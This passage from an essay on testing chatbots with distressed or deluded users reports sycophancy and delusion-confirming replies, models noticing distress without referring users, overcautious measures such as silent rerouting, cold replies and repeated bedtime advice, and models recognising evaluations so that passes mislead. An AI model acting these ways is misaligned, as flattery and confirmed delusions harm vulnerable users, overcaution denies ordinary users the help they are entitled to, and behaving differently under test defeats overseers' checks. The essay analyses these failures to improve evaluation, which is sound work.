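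The same paper contains a good case for intervening. Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't match their values. By this definition, a person can feel completely free in making a choice and still be disempowered. Someone who cuts off his family because a chatbot persuaded him they were spying on him has made his own decision, but on false information. Sharma and colleagues also say that immediate safety should come before empowerment in an acute crisis.

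These positions are compatible because, under both, someone else's judgement should not replace the user's own. The hard question is how much evidence a model needs before it treats a user's judgement as impaired. A flag that is right 6% of the time justifies asking the user a question, but not overriding their decision.

The effect on user autonomy also depends on what the model does. In the medication conversation, withholding approval leaves the woman free to stop, and explaining the risks gives her more information to decide with. Hiding information or steering her without telling her would take some of the decision away from her.

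Anthropic's published rules draw on both positions. The April 2026 version tells Claude not to reinforce beliefs that seem to come from mania or psychosis, to share its concerns openly, and to consider suggesting a professional or a trusted person. Anthropic adds that reasonable disagreement with Claude doesn't count as losing touch with reality, and that Claude should respect people's ability to make informed decisions. But it also tells Claude, in ambiguous cases, to try to make sure the person is happy and "approaching things in a healthy way". Many adults would consider this intrusive. Anthropic also says that shorter replies are safer when a conversation feels "risky or off", but they could easily seem cold.

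OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in a document called the Model Spec. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a principle in September 2025 to "treat our adult users like adults". Users soon accused the company of violating that principle.

### OpenAI's rerouting of emotional conversations

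OpenAI had given some notice of the change. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, it said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which takes longer to think before it answers. It would do this regardless of which model the user had chosen.

Many users had already demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* recounts. On 27 September, according to lex-au, a user reported on X that ChatGPT was passing messages to a different model without telling users. OpenAI confirmed the main point the next day, but the technical details come from users' investigations.

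Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had started testing a system that might switch models in the middle of a chat when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system decided whether to switch separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

The Decoder pointed out that the switch happened in conversations well beyond acute distress, and that users who didn't ask would not necessarily know about it. The widow isn't in acute distress when she talks about her husband, but the topic is emotional.

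TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who argued that adults should be able to choose a model that suits their work and tolerance for risk, and complained of "silent overrides". BusinessGhana reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while critics said OpenAI was treating adults like children and making the service worse.

The complaint about secrecy was the strongest. OpenAI could easily have shown a short notice whenever it switched models. The complaint about choice is harder to settle, because the router may have protected people. GPT-4o did badly with Lee's delusions, and the router may partly explain why Kirgis and colleagues found the model safer in ChatGPT than through the API.

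OpenAI explained the system after users discovered it, and had already set aside 120 days to improve its safety measures. None of these accounts mentions a later change to the router. In the statement, Turley gave no figures for how many messages the router moved or how often it was wrong. An auditor could estimate the error rate by running matched benign conversations in the live product, asking after each reply which model had answered, and counting how often a harmless mention of grief or loneliness led to a switch.

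### Claude's reminders in long conversations

In the second dispute, the trigger could be the length of the conversation. Anthropic sometimes adds a "long-conversation reminder" to the end of a user's message, which it says is meant to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations. This is reasonable, given the evidence that models follow an instruction less reliably as other text accumulates.

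Some users could see the reminder in Claude's displayed reasoning. UX Magazine's *The Long Conversation Problem*, a hostile opinion piece, says it told Claude to stop calling the user's ideas valuable, to look for flaws in them, and to scan the user for symptoms of mental illness. The writer calls this surveillance and objects that it treats a long conversation as suspicious in itself.

Some of the instructions were less unusual than this suggests. In November 2025, Anthropic's main prompt already told Claude to watch for mental-health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops. But the reminder put its instructions next to the user's latest message, and Lu and colleagues found that this message predicts a model's next reply well. The same words may therefore have had more influence there than at the start of a long conversation. That could explain why a friendly collaborator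 seemed to turn cold, although nobody seems to have tested it.

A long conversation is also weak evidence of illness. People writing novels or fixing spreadsheets have them too, so a reminder triggered only by length reaches them along with the few people who need it.

*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* argues that the reminders damage trust, and that if Anthropic strongly suspects a user of bad intentions, it should end the chat instead of adding text to it. The post also criticizes the instructions for Claude's memory feature, which told Claude to keep a professional emotional distance and watch for signs of dependency, such as a user saying "talking to you helps". As the post says, that is usually harmless, and Anthropic could use a separate classifier if it had to watch for unhealthy attachments. The post assumes that nothing terrible would happen without these measures, but admits that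 people inside the company may know better. One commenter disliked the instructions but thought that a professional therapist should follow a similar rule against forming a relationship.

Anthropic has since changed some of its instructions, but it's hard to tell how much the criticism contributed. The April 2026 prompt still lists the reminder and tells Claude to carry on normally when it isn't relevant. Compared with the November 2025 version, it adds an instruction to use a warm tone but no longer says that Claude provides emotional support. The two prompts are for different models, which may explain some of the changes.

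Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the system prompts of Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. According to the automated summary he published, Anthropic removed rules that had stopped Claude from thanking users for reaching out, inviting them to continue or repeating its willingness to talk. But according to Fable 5.1's replies to him, it also received other instructions, including notes on memory, that aren't on the public page. A model's account of its own instructions isn't conclusive, but outsiders can't assume that the published prompt is complete, so they have to test what Claude does at turn 60.

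Testers should look for unwanted care as well as refusals. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (May 2026) reported that nobody, apparently including Anthropic, fully understood why. Noqta says that Claude sometimes told people to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning, and quotes an Anthropic employee who called it "a bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix. Noqta blames the wellbeing instructions and the long-conversation reminder, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. The advice is harmless once but becomes irritating when Claude keeps repeating it.

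### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that it would be a mistake for developers to base decisions about safeguards on user ratings alone, even if users dislike being protected.

The team, two of whose four members work at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations and those with malicious users. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on whether they might disempower the user by distorting their view of reality, making their moral judgements for them, or making or carrying out important personal decisions for them. The researchers call the disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or what they did next.

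Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting reality, meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, in 0.076% of conversations. OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is similar only by coincidence, because it counts users with possible symptoms. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user were more common, at about one conversation in 300.

Moderate or severe potential for any of the three was concentrated in personal topics. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software. In most groups of conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the problem escalated over time, which is another reason to test these at length. Requests for moral verdicts or ready-made messages were usually steadier, so shorter tests may be enough to find them.

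The rates are approximate. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a person's on a four-level scale, but one level is the difference between mild and moderate. Signs that a user had acted on a false belief appeared in only 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had sent a message they regretted appeared in only 0.018%, though many users would never come back to tell Claude.

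The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. People who leave ratings aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, the result shows that a company can't rely on ratings to find these conversations.

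The ratings were different once there were signs of actual harm. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted judgements that weren't theirs gave ratings well below average. This is probably because people can regret a message they sent, while someone who believes a false theory has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it.

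So approval shows that the user liked the conversation, not that the model respected their autonomy. Approval still matters, because a model that people dislike won't help them much. Disapproval doesn't show disrespect either, since the woman with the medication question might give a thumbs-down to an honest reply that left the decision entirely to her. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings could reflect a real and lasting wish to defer. An adult who knowingly asks for a verdict may be exercising her autonomy.

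A better test would check whether the model gave accurate information, described the realistic options and left the user free to disagree. Testers could also ask real users, with their consent, how they feel about the conversation a week or a month later, which simulated users can't tell them. Automated judges also need monitoring here, because Sharma and colleagues found that theirs sometimes treated identical advice differently because one reply had added something like "but you know best". Training a model against such a judge might teach it to add the phrase while remaining just as controlling.

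Training on general preferences probably won't solve the problem of disempowering answers. One study used a preference model, which scores replies during training, to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to provoke such answers. This did not much change how often the answers were disempowering.

### Flattery by topic

Flattery is one reason people might like a conversation that doesn't serve them well. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic used an automatic judge to look for flattery in conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% of the sampled conversations were requests for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships.

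Users pushed back on Claude's answers in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. (These figures don't quite fit together, since they imply an overall rate of about 10%.) The pushback may have caused some of the sycophancy, but people may also push back more in conversations where Claude was already likely to give in.

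Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations with similar pushback. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic notes that many other things changed between the models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training.

One of its examples shows that a model can be less flattering without becoming cold. A user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy, and Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 gave a more honest answer without diagnosing the user. It said that the messages themselves weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

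Flattery in conversations about spirituality will be harder to fix. Because the judge counts a willingness to push back as a good sign, a developer could lower the 38% flattery score by training Claude to argue with believers about their faith, which would make over-restriction worse. To detect this, the developer should pair conversations in which a user claims to be a prophet with ones in which a user talks about ordinary prayer, and have religious people help judge the replies.

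## Acting on the results

A developer who has run both the test conversations and the benign ones has two failure rates, one for harm and one for over-restriction. It is best to decide before testing how low each rate must be for the model to be good enough, because people with a launch date approaching can find reasons to accept almost any result.

### Setting pass marks

A pass mark should specify the harm, the highest acceptable failure rate, and the number of conversations needed to show that the model meets that rate. A model that fails in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure, so a developer who wants to claim a rate below 1% needs roughly 300 conversations with no failures.

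Over-restriction needs its own pass mark, and the same version of the model has to meet both. Suppose the developer will accept over-restriction in at most 10% of benign conversations and runs 200 of them. The model passes with 11 over-restrictive conversations but not with 12, because at 12 the upper end of the 95% interval is just above 10%.

The right measure also depends on the user. A manipulator can keep starting new conversations until one works. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives simulated attackers a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This standard is sensible for requests for help with weapons. Someone in distress is unlikely to start the same conversation fifty times, so the share of conversations in which the model fails is a more useful measure for such users.

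Companies often compare a new model with the previous one instead of using a fixed pass mark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes its mental-health results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 card had described that model's user well-being results as comparable to those of Opus 4.8. A series of models could lose one percentage point with each release, within the margin of error, and be five points worse after five releases.

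Comparisons between models also become unreliable when the test changes. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new tactics. That is a good reason to change a test, but the developer should then run the old model on the updated test too.

### Finding the cause

When a model misses a pass mark, the developer can take a failed conversation, stop it just before the bad reply, and generate 20 new replies from that point. The developer can then change one thing at a time and repeat the process.

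Suppose Model X approves the woman's plan to stop her medication in 14 of the 20 replies. If it still approves it in 13 after the developer removes the friendly small talk, warmth probably isn't the cause. If approvals drop to 3 after the developer replaces the model's earlier promise to support whatever she decides, the model was probably following what it had said earlier. The developer can test the system prompt, the filters and any saved memory in the same way.

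Asking the model to assess how the user is doing before it replies also helps. A model that fails to detect that someone is unwell needs a different fix from one that detects it and carries on anyway.

### Noticing distress and ignoring it

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found that some models notice a problem and carry on. The researchers based 30 fictional users on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Some users thought the AI was sentient or godlike, some depended on it emotionally, and others believed they had a spiritual mission.

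A model played each user in two 16-turn conversations, one with the delusion and one with the same level of distress but no delusion. Both opened with the same calm turns. The distress then grew, and in the last four turns the user talked about self-harm, suicide or harming someone else. Another model judged every reply.

Fewer than 5% of the replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the user's delusion. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% of its replies, and three smaller open-weight models did so in 53% to 61%.

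In the last four turns, OLMo-3-7B directed users to professional or social support in 37.2% of its replies when they had no delusion, but in only 8.3% when they did. Yet when the researchers had the models rate the user's distress before replying, the models recognized moderate distress in at least 88% of these turns, whether or not the user had a delusion.

When the open-weight models validated a deluded user's feelings, 73% to 81% of those replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% in matched conversations without a delusion. Longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer referrals to help when the user was deluded (a correlation of −0.44), but with slightly more when the user was not (+0.26). Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the model to intervene later. These correlations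 fit that explanation but don't prove it.

### Seven remedies compared

The researchers then tried seven remedies on the four open-weight models, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 had little room to improve. The numbers in the table are odds ratios. If a model directs the user to help in 20% of its replies, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.91 raises the odds to about 0.48, or about 32% of replies.

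| Remedy | Confirming a delusion | Enabling harm | Directing the user to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed safety instruction | No clear effect | No clear effect | More often (1.71) |
| Assess distress before each reply | No clear effect | Less (0.36), but not with a delusion | More often (1.88) |
| Assess distress, then write guidance for the reply | No clear effect | Less (0.50) | More often (1.71) |
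| Assess delusion before each reply | No clear effect | – | No clear effect |
| Assess delusion, then write guidance for the reply | Less when the user is deluded (0.40) | Less (0.51) | More often (1.91) |
| Write guidance without an assessment | No clear effect | – | No clear effect |
| Summarise the conversation before each reply | Apparently more | – | Less often (0.61) |

A dash means the main results give no figure. The 0.40 compares the remedy's effect in delusional conversations with its effect in the others.

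The fixed instruction is the simplest remedy because it adds no step before each reply. It made the models mention help more often, but didn't clearly make them less willing to agree with the delusion. Assessing distress reduced harm when the user was not deluded (odds ratio 0.36), but this effect disappeared when the user was deluded. A delusion multiplied the odds ratio by an estimated 2.69, bringing it to about 0.97, which is practically no change.

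Without any remedy, the odds that a model would direct a deluded user to help were 0.43 times the odds for a user who was only distressed. With the remedy that worked best, assessing delusion and then writing guidance, the ratio was still only about 0.7, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

The remedy also relies on the model to recognise a delusion. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged as delusional 62% of the turns in which the user was only distressed, so with this remedy it would often treat distressed users as deluded. A separate, more accurate detector might help.

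Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. The simulated user reacted to each reply, so the conversations diverged under different remedies. A remedy might have worked by improving the reply or by steering the user toward messages that were easier to handle. Replaying identical conversation histories under each remedy would separate these two effects.

The main comparison of remedies also concerns safety, and the automated judge does not reliably measure their effect on empathy. Its agreement with people, where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 to 0.82 on safety but only 0.31 to 0.55 on empathy. A developer who adopts one of these remedies should have people check whether it makes the model colder.

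### Reminding the model every few turns

An occasional reminder would need less computing than an assessment before every reply. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested *periodic grounding*, which means prompting the model repeatedly during a conversation so that it doesn't build on unsupported claims.

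Nine fictional users each had three 12-turn conversations with the model. The model received periodic grounding in one conversation, a single safety-minded persona instruction in another, and neither in the third. Two judge models then scored from −1 to 4 how far it had endorsed unsupported beliefs.

Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). To test whether this could be chance, the researchers reversed the signs of the nine users' individual differences in every possible combination. Only four of the 512 combinations gave an average at least as far from zero (p = 0.0078). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but nine fictional users cannot represent the public.

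Over 12 turns, the single instruction did about as well as the repeated prompts. The average difference was 0.03 points, and the interval makes a difference much larger than 0.2 points in either direction unlikely. Repetition might matter more over 50 turns, since instructions can lose their effect as a conversation grows, but this pilot didn't test that.

Liu and colleagues removed the intervention prompts before judging, but a simple program could still use the model's replies to identify the correct condition out of three 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The judges may therefore have responded partly to differences in style.

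Given this evidence, it makes sense to try a single well-written instruction first. If the model can detect delusions reliably, the next step is to try an assessment of delusion with guidance. Developers who control a model's internals could also limit its movement along the Assistant Axis, though there is limited evidence for doing so in long conversations. Training is slower but can change how the model behaves in every product that uses it.

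### Retesting on new conversations

A developer can't tell whether a remedy works more generally by testing it on the same conversations used to find it. If the developer wrote an instruction after reading 100 failed conversations about medication, the model may now handle those 100 well and still fail when a user wants to stop physiotherapy.

The developer should therefore divide the conversations before starting, use half to diagnose the problem, and leave the other half unread until the remedy is ready. Dividing them by simulated user is safer than dividing them by conversation, because otherwise the same user with the same fears may appear in both halves.

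The hidden half also becomes less reliable as the developer tests more remedies on it. If ten remedies are all useless and each has a 5% chance of looking effective by luck, the chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer who tries ten remedies should choose one using the first half and test only that one on the hidden half.

The retest should include the benign conversations and the short tests, because fixing one failure can cause another. In at least some of the conversations, the model should write all its own replies.

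### What OpenAI and Anthropic test now

OpenAI introduced test sets for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025, with an update to GPT-5. The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September 2026, describes a more demanding test covering mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user responds to what the model says. OpenAI checks every reply against its policies and reports the share that comply. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. The card's description of the test doesn't include the number of turns per conversation, and the share of compliant replies doesn't show how many conversations included a reply that broke policy.

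OpenAI also tests ambiguous conversations about self-harm and violence, in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. It repeats these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. It reports over-refusal as well as harm, and says Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats.

In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons, worse in those about surveillance and influence operations, and about the same on mental health and child safety. A single overall score would have hidden these differences. The model rarely refused harmless requests. The card's summary of these results doesn't give the number of turns.

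Anthropic ran a replay test of how well newer models recover from older models' mistakes. It reports that Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the company's best scores so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. But the improvements it describes, such as avoiding irreversible actions and staying within set limits, are not evidence about how the model treats a lonely or deluded user.

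Outside testing can also have little to do with psychological pressure. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined before release whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It says its summary doesn't assess the model's alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested Astra mainly for unauthorised hacking, sabotage and deception. In their accounts of their multi-turn tests, neither company gives a separate result for identity reframing or reports following up real users.

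### When a pass is misleading

A model may pass because it recognises the test. One sign of this is reasoning that mentions an evaluation, which Apollo Research found in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. Astra's reasoning may mention evaluations more or less often in emotional conversations, which Apollo wasn't testing.

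Setting aside replies that mention a test is useful, but a model can recognise a test without saying so, so it also helps to measure how realistic the test is. OpenAI had a model compare real coding sessions with simulated continuations and pick the real one. It chose the simulation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Testers could make the same comparison between chats with simulated users and real chats from people who had consented. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic relied on internal pilot use and on test environments it believed the model couldn't distinguish from real use. He is not sure this solves the problem, but pilot use at least shows how the model behaves with real people.

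Training can also fit the test's personas too closely, so that a model fails with, for example, 2% of the familiar simulated users but 15% of new ones. To check for this, the tester should have someone else write new personas, use a different model to play them, and try a different judge. OpenAI does something similar when it tests its safeguards against known attacks, taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it did not use to generate training data.

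Sometimes the product differs from the version that passed testing. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse in some ways, and that changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed this. Another company's app built on the same model has its own prompt, so it may still have the problem.

The same model can also end up in a very different product. On 29 September, almost four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to the model's card about always-on agents that run on it. A good score in a chat is weak evidence of how an always-available companion will behave. Any difference in version, prompt, filters or memory between the tested system and the live product is a sign that the results may not carry over. Testers can check by repeating a sample of the conversations in the live product, at launch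 and after each significant change.

Finally, a model can pass by giving colder replies. Signs include shorter replies, early referrals and a drop in warmth while the safety score rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both did very well on safety in Aquilina and colleagues' study. But on a scale from 0 to 2 for dismissing the user's emotions in delusional conversations, Haiku scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38. The judge was unreliable on this measure, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A blind comparison of matched benign conversations from before and after the change can check for this problem.

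### A checklist for published claims

A claim that a model resists psychological pressure deserves little weight if it comes without the number of turns, the version tested or a result for over-restriction. A reader should ask:

- Which pressures did the testers apply, and did they test any of them separately?
- How many turns did the conversations have, and did the model write its own earlier replies?
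- Which version did they test, on what date, and with which prompt, filters and memory?
- Did they set the pass marks before they saw the results?
- How many conversations failed, out of how many, and how bad was the worst reply?
- Who judged the replies, and how often did people agree with the judge?
- Did the developer keep these conversations and personas out of training?
- How often was the same version over-restrictive in matched benign conversations?
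- If outsiders tested the model, did they test it for psychological pressure or for something else?
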